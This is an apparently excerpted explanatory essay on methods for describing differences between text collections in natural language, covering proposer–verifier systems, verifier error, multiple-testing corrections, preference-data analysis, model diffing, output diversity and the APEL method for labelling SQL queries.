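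If the verifier answers yes when the text from D₁ comes first and no when it comes second, the pair scores 1. The opposite answers score 0. Two yeses or two noes score 0.5, because the verifier hasn't distinguished between the texts. A verifier that answered yes to everything would therefore give every phrase 0.5, rather than the perfect score it would give if asked only the first question.

Newer models also need this precaution. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) showed twelve model judges pairs of responses in both orders. On average, they picked whichever response came first both times in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second both times in 4.2%. They kept the same verdict after a swap only 64.8% of the time. In *OSCAR* (2026), one judge chose the first response in more than 99% of its judgements on swapped pairs.

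Swapping the order stops this bias from favouring either collection, but the affected pairs then provide no information. If the verifier picks the same position in both orders on 30% of pairs, whatever the texts, the estimate in the military example falls from 0.70 to 0.64. The system only has to rank phrases, so this matters only if some phrases lose more than others. That could happen, because the judges in *PRIMEAPE* were more biased by position when assessing relevance than when assessing naturalness. A good phrase could then rank below a worse one just because it is harder for the verifier to apply.

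### Sixty candidates from a few samples

A verifier can only test phrases, so Zhong and colleagues used a second model, a version of GPT-3 they called the proposer, to write them. They gave it five texts from each collection, followed by the words "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1", and let it finish the sentence.

Without constraints, GPT-3 tended to write descriptions such as "is more positive, while sentences from group 0 are ungrammatical", which makes two claims, the second about a whole group. The researchers prevented this by banning words such as "group" and ending the description at the first comma or full stop.

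A sample of ten texts can mislead a model as easily as a person, especially if the two collections overlap. The team therefore trained a separate classifier to tell the collections apart and ranked the texts by the classifier's confidence. They drew some samples from the top 5% of texts, some from the top 20% and some from all of them. They drew ten sets of samples at each of these three levels and took two completions per set, which gave 3 × 10 × 2 = 60 candidates.

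Patterns are easier to notice in the most distinctive texts, but they may be rare in the rest of the collection. The verifier therefore tests each candidate phrase on random pairs and ranks the phrases by estimated CA. The user sees the top five.

### Training data that people could check in seconds

Neither GPT-3 nor UnifiedQA had learned this task, and no suitable training data existed, so the researchers made their own, starting with the hypotheses instead of the texts. They thought of ten, showed GPT-3 five at a time, and added new ones it suggested until they had 302. Some were shallow, such as containing "yay" at the end of a sentence. Others were about topics or opinions, such as "loves school" or "supports universal healthcare".

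GPT-3 then wrote texts to fit each hypothesis. The researchers banned the obvious words for each hypothesis, because a text like "I love school" for "loves school" would only teach the models to match words. One text that fits without those words is "My advisor is really helpful and I learned a lot."

For texts that didn't fit a hypothesis, they mostly used texts written for other hypotheses. A text written for another hypothesis is unlikely to be about microwaves, but it could easily be in the past tense. So for hypotheses like "uses past tense", they wrote opposites, such as "uses future tense", and used the texts that fitted the opposites. Adding these opposites brought the total to 352 hypotheses, with 15 texts each.

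Three crowdworkers judged whether each text fitted its hypothesis, and the majority decided. They earned four cents per task, which the researchers timed at about eight seconds. If each task covered one judgement, checking all 5,280 texts cost only about $630. Where fewer than five texts passed, the researchers wrote more themselves.

These judgements are about as reliable as human judgements can be, because one or two sentences contain everything the annotator needs. The reliability of the final description depends on whether a verifier trained on invented sentences about microwaves and school is accurate on the same kind of question about real sentences.

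### How often the phrases matched people's descriptions

To test the system, Zhong and colleagues took 54 classification tasks, such as telling texts about sport from other texts. Each task had one or more descriptions written by people, 2.2 on average. The researchers graded 1,350 phrases from the system against these descriptions, without knowing which version had produced each phrase. An A meant mostly the same meaning, and a B meant close but different, as with "is about sports team" and "is about sports". A C meant a different but highly correlated meaning, and a D meant unrelated.

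The table counts a task as a success if a phrase got an A or a B. "Smaller" means a proposer with 13 billion parameters, and "larger" means one with 175 billion.

| System | Success in the top five | Success with the top phrase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Larger proposer, trained, with verifier | 76% | 59% |
| Smaller proposer, trained, with verifier | 61% | 44% |
| Smaller proposer, untrained, with verifier | 31% | 20% |
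| Smaller proposer, untrained, no verifier | 7% | 6% |
| Verifier choosing from the 302 training hypotheses | 19% | 13% |

Adding the verifier raised the untrained proposer's success from 7% to 31%, which means that many of its 60 candidates must have been worse than others it had already found. The last row shows that the trained proposers weren't just repeating phrases from their training. The researchers didn't have the resources to test systematically how much the verifier adds once the proposer is trained, but they found that trained proposers sometimes still produced irrelevant phrases or wrote at length about a single sample, and that the verifier helped remove these outputs.

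The gap between the two columns is a good reason to show people several phrases. For the best system, the verifier ranked a close description first on 32 of the 54 tasks and in the top five on 41. If people judged all five phrases, the verifier would only have to get the right one into the top five. By the slides' estimate, this would cost about $50 at 100 pairs per phrase, compared with $600 for all 60 phrases.

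In one experiment, people did judge the pairs. The team grouped 9,992 sentences from Wikipedia articles into 64 clusters by similarity and picked ten of the clusters at random. One of the researchers read 20 sentences from each of the ten and described what they had in common. He then chose the best of the system's top five phrases for each cluster. Crowdworkers compared pairs using each description. The system's phrases had an average CA of 0.80, compared with 0.77 for the researcher's own.

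With ten clusters and one expert, that difference is too small to show that the system was better. The system and the person also achieved the 0.80 together, since he chose from its five phrases. The result is still encouraging for human oversight, because the person only had to recognise a good description, which took less work than writing one.

### When the human description was wrong

Checking whether a system's description matches a person's is a poor test if the person was mistaken. Several research groups had used SUBJ, a dataset of sentences labelled "subjective" or "objective", to test whether models could recognise opinions. The system described the objective sentences as plot summaries of films and the subjective ones as quotations from film reviews.

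Zhong and colleagues went back to the 2004 paper that introduced SUBJ. The dataset's creators had collected 5,000 review snippets from Rotten Tomatoes and 5,000 sentences from plot summaries on IMDb, so the system's phrases were more accurate than the standard description. Zhong had missed this in an earlier paper, as had others. A model can do well on SUBJ by recognising film reviews, even if it is bad at recognising opinions about anything else.

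The researchers had already given both of these phrases a D for being unrelated to the human descriptions. The best system got only six Ds, and if the two for SUBJ count as successes, its success rate rises from 76% to 80%. Some of the other failures were real. For example, the closest phrase for questions asking about an entity was "contains a word that rhymes with 'tree'".

The system also found, unexpectedly, that the spam in a popular collection of text messages had more hyperlinks than the other messages. To test whether a spam filter trained on the collection would simply detect links, the team trained a classifier that was 99% accurate on this data, then gave it ten of their own messages about research, all containing links. The classifier marked all ten as spam, but none of them once the team removed the links.

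Although the test used only ten messages, each served as its own control because only the link changed. The comparison of the two collections had shown only that links and spam occur together, but removing the links showed that the classifier relied on them. In both cases, the researchers used the phrase to decide where to look, then confirmed it with other evidence.

### The best of many may just be lucky

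The top score among 60 phrases is more likely to be inflated by chance than the score of a phrase tested alone. If all 60 were useless, with a true CA of 0.5, and each estimate had an independent standard error of about 0.017, the highest would still score about 0.54 on average. This matters little for a phrase that scores 0.70, but a score of 0.54 could reflect a real difference of eight percentage points or none at all.

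Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, added safeguards against this. They compared a language model's responses before and after a change to it. One model suggested a difference based on about 20 pairs of responses. A second model was then given the suggested difference and a response to a new prompt, but not told which version had written the response. It scored from 0 to 100 how well the response matched one version's supposed behaviour.

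Pope and colleagues used these scores to calculate the AUC, the chance that a random response from one version scores higher than a random response from the other, with ties counting half. This equals CA with ties counted as ½. The second model sees one response at a time, so there is no order to swap. They accepted a hypothesis only if it passed a significance test corrected for the number of hypotheses tried, which aims to keep false hypotheses to 5% of those accepted.

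They tried this on a model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. On prompts about personality and values, none of the 135 suggested differences passed. For a model trained on another model's step-by-step reasoning, about 108 of 135 passed. If the method tended to find differences that weren't there, it would have found some for the first model too. Suggesting and testing a hypothesis cost about nine cents on average.

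A description that lists many traits can pass the test even if one is wrong, because the others still give the second model clues. One accepted hypothesis about the reasoning model mentioned narrative asides, contradictory claims, endorsement of problematic statements, step-by-step analysis and ethical limits. Zhong and colleagues avoided such lists by cutting phrases off at the first comma, though this limited what the phrases could express.

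### When the verifier makes mistakes

Zhong and colleagues tested their verifiers on the human-written descriptions. The average CA was well below 1 even for the largest verifier. They took this as a sign that the ranking was imperfect, but some of the shortfall may have come from overlapping collections or from wrong descriptions, like those for SUBJ. In the spam case, the verifier was worse at spotting hyperlinks than a simple rule would have been.

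The harm from the verifier's mistakes depends on whether they are equally common in both collections. If the verifier misjudged 13% of the texts in each, then in the military example it would find the property in about 57% of D₁ and 28% of D₀, and CA would fall from 0.70 to 0.65. The measured difference between the collections would shrink but not disappear.

Verifier errors matter more when a property is rare. If 2% of D₁ and none of D₀ has some property, a verifier with a 13% error rate would mark 14.5% of D₁ and 13% of D₀ as having it, which gives a CA of 0.507. No test on 400 pairs could distinguish that from 0.5. Only about one in eight of the texts marked in D₁ would really have the property.

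People make such mistakes too. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) measured the 13% error rate when crowdworkers marked which images fitted a short description. The descriptions were of what neurons in image-recognition models respond to, which is the same kind of claim about a large collection. If 1% of images fit a description, an image that gets one yes from a worker with that error rate has only a 6% chance of fitting. Three independent yeses raise the chance to 75%.

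Random sampling also wastes effort when a property is rare, because most samples don't contain it. Oikarinen and colleagues had a cheap model guess which images fitted the description and showed people more of the images that mattered most for the test. They then gave each of those images less weight to correct for the oversampling. If a kind of image is 10% of the collection but 50% of the sample, each one counts for 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. This method needed about a thirtieth as many labels to reach the same accuracy.

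Mistakes that are more common in one collection than in the other can make the two appear to differ when they don't. Suppose 30% of the texts in each collection are about politics, but the verifier also says yes to a tenth of the other texts in D₁ because they contain gossip about politicians' families. It will label 37% of D₁ and 30% of D₀ as political, which gives a CA of 0.535. That is about two standard errors above 0.5 with 400 pairs, and more than six with 4,000. Adding pairs makes the false difference look more certain, as it does with errors that annotators share.

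*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) measured how often this could affect conclusions in social science, using 18 models, 37 annotation tasks and 2,361 hypothesis tests. By choosing among the models and prompts tested, a careless or dishonest researcher could have found a false effect in 94.4% of cases where there was none. This figure doesn't measure how often it happens by accident. The paper also found that high accuracy on the annotation task didn't prevent wrong conclusions. A small set of human judgements can correct a biased model's average, but people have to make them on the two collections in question.

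### Phrases with more than one reading

Zhong and colleagues define h_s by what people think, so the definition of a phrase depends on which people you ask. This makes no difference for "contains a question" but can matter a lot for "is offensive". *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) asked politically diverse participants to rate how toxic posts were. More conservative participants, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic.

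If D₁ consisted of anti-Black posts and D₀ of harmless posts in African American English, the CA of "is toxic" would depend on which annotators were used. A majority vote would produce a single number and hide their disagreement. A narrower phrase, such as "insults people because of their race", would probably reduce the disagreement, though some would remain.

Models may interpret words differently from people. Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025), in *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, looked for words that change a model's writing in ways people don't expect. Llama 3 8B, a small model, wrote more dishonest text 97% of the time when asked to be "enthusiastic". Mistral 7B, also small, produced more "harassing" text when it edited text to be "witty".

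Those experiments were about writing, but Jones and colleagues warn that a model with the same associations might count dishonest text as enthusiastic when it evaluates. It would then be testing a different hypothesis from the one the user reads, and the CA would not show this. Having people judge a hundred of the same pairs would be a cheap way to check.

### True phrases that miss the real difference

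Two properties that usually occur together get similar scores, whichever one explains the difference. In the 54 tasks, the researchers gave a C to "is about earthquake" for texts about people who need shelter. Someone acting on that description would miss people who lost their homes in a flood.

*Explaining Datasets in Words* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a clearer example from an encyclopedia dataset. Its method found the phrase "sports" where the correct answer was "athlete". The two phrases mean different things but picked out almost the same texts, with an F1 of 0.98, so more random pairs from that dataset would hardly help to choose between them. You would need texts that fit one phrase and not the other, such as articles about stadiums. The researchers who removed links from their own messages were creating such texts.

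Sometimes the phrase is right but a third factor explains the difference. Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, mention earlier research in which talk of national parks helped to predict a politician's party. This happened because states differ in both their amount of public land and their mix of parties, not because parks are a partisan subject. Comparing only politicians from the same state would remove most of this effect.

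Comparing within groups can also reveal differences that don't appear in the overall figures. Suppose 60% of one party's speeches and 20% of the other's mention a topic before 2011, and the shares swap afterwards. With equal numbers of speeches from each period, both parties mention it in 40% of their speeches overall, and the CA is 0.5. The CA is 0.70 for the earlier period and 0.30 for the later one.

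Xu and colleagues used summaries of bills in Congress to build an artificial dataset with reversals like this. A standard method recovered the true differences with an average similarity of 0.48, and a version that accounted for the time period reached 0.60. But the researcher has to know which groups to compare, because the method can't detect that the period matters. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work suggesting that complete reversals are rare in practice.

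### Differences that take more than one phrase

Even a phrase with no competing explanation may describe only part of the difference. Suppose half of D₁ is about sport and half about cooking, and D₀ contains neither. "Is about sport" and "is about cooking" would each have a CA of 0.75, but neither would describe D₁ well. The system can list both, but a list doesn't show that each covers a different half of D₁.

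The 2024 method by Zhong, Wang and colleagues learns several phrases at once and gives each a weight. A model marks each text 1 for a phrase it fits and 0 for a phrase it doesn't, and the probability of a text is proportional to e raised to the sum of the weights of the phrases it fits. For example, with a weight of −5 for "is in English" and 3 for "is sports-related", the most likely texts are about sport and not in English. A user can read the weights to see which phrases matter and whether each makes a text more or less likely.

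The original system finds a phrase that helps to tell which collection a text came from. A reader of *early 2022 paper round up*, a post introducing the system, commented that this phrase "need not capture all or even most of the differences". Checking a summary claim by claim has the same weakness.

The comment also suggested measuring what the phrase leaves out by comparing it with a classifier trained to tell the two collections apart. If the classifier gets 95% of pairs right and people using only the phrase get 70%, the phrase accounts for (0.70 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50), or about 44%, of the classifier's advantage over guessing. The rest comes from differences that the phrase doesn't mention.

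## Deciding whether a true description of a distribution is useful

Testing a phrase on enough random pairs can show that it is true, but the phrase may still be useless. Suppose you compare news stories from 2008 with stories from 2007 to learn how the topics changed. "Contains news from 2008" distinguishes the two collections perfectly but doesn't describe any change in topics.

That example comes from *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, the 2023 paper in which Zhong and several colleagues revised the proposer–verifier method. They judge validity and relevance separately. Validity is whether the phrase is truer of one collection than of the other, and checking it takes many samples. Relevance is whether the phrase helps with what the user wants to find out, which someone who knows the goal can usually judge in seconds from the phrase alone.

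### Giving the proposer a goal

The 2022 proposer saw only samples from the two collections, so it could describe any difference it noticed. In the new version, the prompt also explains where the texts came from, who wants to compare them and what that person hopes to learn. GPT-3 then suggests 60 phrases, and a verifier tests them. The measure of validity is

V(h) = average of T(h, x) over collection A − average of T(h, x) over collection B

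where T(h, x) is how certain people are that phrase h is true of text x. Three crowdworkers each choose an answer between "certainly yes" (1) and "certainly no" (0), and T is the average. If everyone is certain, V is the difference between the shares of A and B that have the property, and classification accuracy equals ½ + V/2. In one comparison, reviewers of Air Canada's low-cost subsidiary mentioned a lack of legroom more often than reviewers of Air Canada itself, with a V of 0.16. A person given one review of each airline and only that phrase would match them correctly about 58% of the time.

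The researchers scored usefulness separately, from 0 to 2, on three criteria. Their instructions gave these examples:

| Criterion | Goal | Scores 0 | Scores 1 | Scores 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance | Learn which writing style convinces readers | "argue for abortion" | "use the word 'I'" | "write in first person" |
| Novelty | Improve an airline's flights | "contain more negative language" | "complain about the crew members" | "mention a language barrier with the crew members" |
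| Significance | Find out what customers dislike about a product | "accuses the team pushing out a bad product" | "asks for a more durable product" | "says the wrench is missing" |

A phrase is novel if someone who knows the goal but hasn't seen the texts would find it hard to think of in five minutes. Raters assume each phrase is true, so an implausible one can still score highly.

Three of the researchers rated 400 phrases for 100 goals, without knowing which phrases came from a prompt that included the goal. Including the goal raised average relevance from 1.20 to 1.68, novelty from 0.97 to 1.24 and significance from 1.05 to 1.56. The share of irrelevant phrases fell from 32% to 12%. The raters agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.56 for relevance and 0.37 for novelty. They also stood in for users, because members of the team had written the goals.

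Crowdworkers who rated the same phrases for relevance also gave higher scores to the ones written with the goal, but the gap was much smaller (1.56 against 1.44). Their individual ratings had a rank correlation of 0.10 with the researchers', compared with 0.71 between researchers. GPT-4's ratings correlated better with the researchers', at 0.45. The crowdworkers may have been careless, or a few lines about someone else's goal may not be enough to judge by. Either way, relevance is easy to judge only for someone who has the goal or understands it well.

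The team also built 300 pairs of artificial collections that differed in two ways, only one of which matched the goal. If the goal was to compare topics, for example, one collection might be in English and mostly about sport, and the other in French and mostly about art. With GPT-4 as the proposer, the system's top phrase was correct 27% of the time when the system was given the goal and 15% when it wasn't. Even with the goal, it was correct only 8% of the time when the system picked one of GPT-4's phrases at random instead of using the verifier. The verifier ranked phrases by validity alone, so it would usually have ranked "is in English" above "is about sport" if the proposer had suggested both. This may partly explain why even the best version was usually wrong.

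### Testing many phrases at once

A system that tests thousands of phrases will report some differences that don't exist. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two collections don't differ. Suppose a system tests 100 phrases, of which 10 are true, and accepts every phrase with a p-value below 0.05. It will accept four or five of the 90 false phrases by chance. If it also accepts eight of the true ones, at least a third of the phrases it accepts are false.

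The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of even one false discovery below 5%, but it discards many true ones. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false discoveries among the phrases accepted. You sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the k-th of m values with

limit = (k / m) × q

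where q is the share of false discoveries you are willing to tolerate. You then find the last p-value that is within its limit and accept that phrase and every phrase above it. Here is an invented example with six phrases and q = 0.05:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Below 0.05? | Accepted by Benjamini–Hochberg? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.008 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.017 | Yes | Yes |
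| 3 | 0.034 | 0.025 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.033 | Yes | No |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.042 | No | No |
| 6 | 0.620 | 0.050 | No | No |

Without a correction, you would accept four phrases. Benjamini–Hochberg accepts two, and Bonferroni, which applies the first limit to every phrase, accepts one.

The 2023 system produced 3,296 discoveries from 675 real comparisons. The researchers picked 21 that looked relevant and likely to be confirmed, and paid crowdworkers about $1,500 in total to check them on fewer than 200 texts each. Checking all 3,296 at that rate would have cost about $235,000. The researchers accepted 13 of the 21, using Benjamini–Hochberg with q = 0.10. As I read that rule, the weakest of the 13 should have failed, because its p-value was 0.070 and the limit for the thirteenth of 21 is 0.062.

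Correcting for 21 tests was enough, even though the 21 phrases came from thousands of candidates, because the crowdworkers checked them on new texts. The researchers had split each collection in half and let the system use only one half. Choosing phrases for their high scores on that half inflates their scores there, but not on the other half.

Checking with people also exposed errors that no correction for chance would catch. For the 13 accepted phrases, the verifier's estimates of V averaged 0.29 and the crowdworkers' averaged 0.12. For a phrase about business and finance keywords, the verifier estimated V at 0.35, with a p-value of around 10⁻⁹⁵, while the crowdworkers' judgements gave a V of 0.08, with a p-value of 0.029.

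### What preference datasets reward

Researchers have since used similar methods to find out which qualities annotators favour when they compare responses. *Inverse Constitutional AI* did this in 2024 by having a model turn comparisons into written principles. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) studied seven datasets and separated what each dataset can measure from what its annotators prefer. If both responses in every pair are equally formal, for example, the dataset can't show whether annotators like formality.

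Their method has three steps:

1. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns 32 features that describe how the two responses in a pair differ. On average, only four of them apply to any one pair.
2. A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the difference in a phrase. Another model applies the phrase to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep it only if the results correlate with the feature after a Bonferroni correction.
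3. A regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of being chosen, holding length constant.

On Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of being preferred by 31 percentage points, and formatting such as headings and bold text raised it by 19. Many of the refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, and users had chosen the unsafe alternative. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, annotators preferred refusals to responses that went along with violent or illegal requests. A developer who combines the two datasets therefore trains on contradictory preferences.

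Movva and colleagues had three outside machine-learning researchers rate 47 phrases that predicted annotators' choices. By the median rating, all 47 were clear and 41 were helpful, meaning that the rater would explore them further. The raters didn't judge the data behind the phrases, so their ratings test usefulness rather than truth.

The other check used annotators' written explanations of their choices. A model judged that 60.4% of 5,000 explanations matched at least one of the four features active in the corresponding pair, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. Chance matches were fairly common, but the gap is large.

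Readers can draw the wrong lesson even from a clear phrase that predicts people's choices. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of being chosen by 34 points. The examples suggest that annotators rejected these responses because the user hadn't asked about sustainability. In one, the user wanted elegant outfits for a formal event, and the rejected response advised renting or buying second-hand. Indifference to the environment seems less likely, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on such choices might also penalise sustainability when a user does ask about it.

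The strongest evidence that a phrase is useful comes from acting on it. Movva and colleagues reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 Arena comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test was 46.2%, compared with 8.9% without the reversals, and its other scores barely changed. They used the phrase to identify which comparisons to look at, but they still had to decide that the users' choices were the wrong ones to learn from.

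### Useful differences between two models

Developers face the same question when they compare a new model with an old one. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, argue that a good description should hold on new prompts, be interesting, and be neither too specific nor too vague. They split the first requirement into two numbers:

frequency = pairs of responses where the behaviour distinguishes the models / all pairs

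accuracy = those pairs where the description picks the right model / pairs where the behaviour distinguishes the models

One model had learned to give risky financial advice. The description "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful" applied to only 3.4% of pairs (its frequency) but identified the right model in all of them (its accuracy). If the remaining pairs count as ties, its classification accuracy is 0.034 + 0.966 / 2 ≈ 0.517. A description of a trivial stylistic difference would get the same score if it applied to every pair and identified the right model 51.7% of the time. Ranking descriptions by this score alone could therefore put the difference a developer most needs to know about far down the list.

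Three language models rated how interesting the descriptions were, so the study doesn't show whether people would find them interesting. The researchers did check some of the descriptions directly, and found, for example, that a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used tables in 13.9% of its responses, compared with 0.7% for the stable version. But neither method they tested revealed that another model had learned to assume its user was female, because its responses to ordinary prompts rarely reflected that assumption.

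Pope and colleagues tested their method on differences they had created by instructing a model to adopt one of 36 personas. In every run, at least one accepted hypothesis described the persona, according to a model judge that agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. They also examined a model after ten edits to its factual knowledge, including one about Tirana, the capital of Albania. The edited model often described entertainers as political figures with links to Albania or the Soviet Union. Standard yes-or-no personality questions had shown almost no change. The description of entertainers as political figures is more useful than one that merely distinguishes the models, because a developer who knew about the edits could recognise the likely cause at once.

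### Preferences about a whole range of outputs

Some of the properties people want from a model's outputs belong only to the outputs as a group. A user who asks for ten story ideas wants ten different ones, and a developer may want a model's invented scientists to include both men and women. A thousand stories about male physicists with no women in them are unbalanced as a group, even though no single story is.

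Comparisons of single outputs can't express this kind of preference. Suppose one model always recommends Yellowstone for a summer trip, and another recommends Yellowstone half the time and Acadia the other half. If annotators like both parks equally, each model will win half its comparisons, however much the annotators value variety. The reward model has the same limitation, because a model's average reward is

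p(Yellowstone) × r(Yellowstone) + p(Acadia) × r(Acadia)

If Yellowstone scores 1.0 and Acadia 0.9, always recommending Yellowstone averages 1.0 and alternating between the two averages 0.95. No mixture can beat the best single answer, so training pushes the model towards repeating it. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which preserves some variety, but the penalty doesn't depend on how much variety people want.

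Trained models repeat themselves. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, sampled ten responses per prompt from two versions of Llama 3 8B. The version without alignment training gave an average of 8.13 responses with different meanings, and the aligned version gave 2.58. The aligned version's individual responses were much better, with an average reward of 7.62 compared with 1.28. Alignment here includes more than training on comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss of variety comparisons caused.

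A judge has to see several outputs together to assess their variety. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives a model judge four responses to the same prompt and asks it to rate variety of form and variety of perspective separately, each from 1 to 5. The ratings are separate because four differently worded responses can all make the same argument.

People who work with language models don't agree on what variety means either. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers, ten of them PhD students, about how they judge a model's range of outputs. The participants talked about diversity and similarity but had no shared definition of either for text. One had asked for stories about a boy and his pet and got many different plots, all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido. "Is that similar?" the participant asked. Another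 called this kind of judgement an "impression test". Some wanted variety for fiction or artificial training data, while others wanted only the wording to change and the meaning to stay fixed.

The number of outputs they needed ranged from a handful to hundreds. Some of that range makes sense, because they were looking for different things. If a model uses the same name in 60% of its stories, the name will almost certainly appear at least three times in ten samples. But ten samples have only about a 10% chance of including a fault that occurs in 1% of outputs, and it takes about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

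Reading hundreds of outputs is tiring, so Reif and colleagues built a tool that merges them into a graph, with shared wording drawn as shared paths. They compared it with a plain list in three studies with crowdworkers:

| Task | People in the analysis | More accurate display | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Say which of two sets of outputs is more diverse | 36 of 47 | Graph | 12 points |
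| Answer questions about 20 outputs from one prompt | 26 of 44 | List | 6 points |
| Answer questions comparing 20 outputs from each of two prompts | 40 of 40 | List | 10 points |

The analysis left out people who ran out of time on one of the displays. In the diversity task, the correct answer was whichever set came from the higher temperature setting, which makes a model's word choice more random. This let the researchers score answers, but it leaves open the question their interviewees couldn't settle. When they asked a model to name a Greek god or goddess at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9, it kept answering Zeus and changed only the phrasing.

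Annotators could compare groups of outputs instead of single ones, which would record a preference for variety. But comparing two groups of ten takes ten times as much reading as an ordinary comparison and produces only one choice. When the goal is balance, it may take less work to ask people which property should vary and by how much, then measure that property on a sample. If a developer wants half of a model's invented scientists to be women, 400 outputs are enough to estimate the actual share with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. This method wouldn't have revealed the stories about Joe and Fido unless a person or a proposer had thought to check the names.

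## Asking about an output's behaviour instead of the output

Someone who doesn't know a programming language can't read a program written in it, but they can often say what the program should do in a particular case. A system called APEL relies on this. Zhong, Snell and colleagues describe it in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (2023), the published version of their 2022 paper on database queries.

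APEL asks annotators easy questions whose answers show which of several hard-to-read outputs is correct. For a request to list the students who own both a cat and a dog, APEL shows the annotator a small table in which one student named Alice has a dog and another student named Alice has a cat, and asks which list of names is right. An annotator who picks a list without Alice has rejected the query that treats the two Alices as one person, without ever seeing that query.

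### From a request to a program

APEL has five steps:

1. A model writes many candidate programs for a request. A program's prior probability is how often the model wrote it.
2. A search finds a small database on which the likeliest candidates give different results.
3. An annotator sees the request, the database and up to six results, and picks the right result or "none of the above".
4. APEL raises the probability of the programs that give the chosen result and lowers the probability of the others.
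5. The annotator answers up to three questions per request, or fewer if one program's probability passes 0.9.

For each request, the researchers drew 4,000 queries from Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. Queries that look different can do the same thing, so the researchers grouped those that gave identical results on 1,000 random databases. They kept the 16 most common groups as candidates.

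Step 4 uses Bayes' rule:

new P(s) = old P(s) × P(answer | s is correct) / total

where s is a program and the total is the sum of the same product over all the candidates. The middle term depends on how often annotators make mistakes. Zhong and colleagues first assumed that an annotator knows the answer with probability 0.7 and otherwise picks at random.

Suppose three candidates, A, B and C, have priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. On the chosen database, A gives one result, and B and C both give another. The annotator picks B and C's result. With two options, an annotator picks the right one with probability 0.7 + 0.3 / 2 = 0.85 and the wrong one with probability 0.15.

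| Program | Prior | P(answer) if this program is correct | Product | New probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.090 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.255 | 0.59 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.085 | 0.20 |

B is now the most likely program, but A is still possible. If a second annotator gives the opposite answer to the same question, the probabilities go back to exactly 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A system that deleted every program that conflicted with an answer would have permanently ruled out A, even if the first annotator had misread the table.

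### Choosing a database that is informative and small

To choose the database, APEL estimates how much the answer would reduce its uncertainty. It measures uncertainty by entropy, in bits:

H(p) = −Σ p(s) × log₂ p(s)

Entropy is 0 when one program is certain and 4 bits when 16 programs are equally likely. The expected information gain of a database i is

IG(i) = H(p) − Σ P(r) × H(p after answer r)

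where the sum covers the possible answers, and P(r) is how likely each answer is given the current probabilities.

In the example, the entropy starts at 1.30 bits. The annotator has a 57% chance of picking A's result, which would leave 0.57 bits, and a 43% chance of picking the other, which would leave 1.38. The average is 0.92, so the expected gain is 0.38 bits. The less likely answer increases the uncertainty because it makes the favourite less probable without making any one alternative a clear replacement.

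The best choice would be a database on which all three programs give different results, which would provide 0.53 bits of information. A database on which only C's result differs would provide 0.15 bits, and one on which all three agree would provide none.

If APEL chose databases by information gain alone, it could pick one with thousands of records. That database would probably expose differences between the candidates, but nobody could work out the right result by eye. The formula doesn't penalise this, because the annotator model treats people as equally accurate on large and small databases. Zhong and colleagues therefore allowed at most 30 records. A size limit alone wouldn't be enough either, since most programs return nothing on a nearly empty database.

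The search starts with many large random databases and keeps the most informative one. It then deletes a random 5% of the records at a time. If a deletion makes the database less informative, the search tries up to 20 different deletions before accepting the least harmful one.

Very small databases can make a question confusing. An annotator asked for the highest age in a group may not know what to answer if the group is empty, and may suspect a trick if it has only one person. To avoid this, the researchers added deliberately wrong programs to the list during the search. One always returned nothing, and others left out a step such as taking the maximum. The search then favoured databases on which the real candidates gave different results from the wrong programs, so that each step in the request would affect the answer.

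### Eleven students and 240 requests

Zhong and colleagues recruited 11 university students who weren't studying computer science and had never used SQL, the query language. The students watched a 12-minute video, then worked through requests from the Spider collection in sets of 30. An average of 2.5 students handled each of the 240 requests, and each student answered an average of 1.84 questions per request, using databases that averaged eight records. Students spent one to two hours on a set and earned $15 to $25 for it. Across the 2.5 students, each request therefore took 5 to 10 minutes of work and cost $1.25 to $2.08.

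| Difficulty of request | Codex's top choice | APEL with students | Original expert labels | Correct program among the candidates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 78% | 83% | 93% | 91% |
| Medium | 65% | 80% | 78% | 91% |
| Hard | 43% | 73% | 63% | 92% |
| Extra hard | 36% | 47% | 50% | 69% |
| All | 59% | 75% | 75% | 88% |

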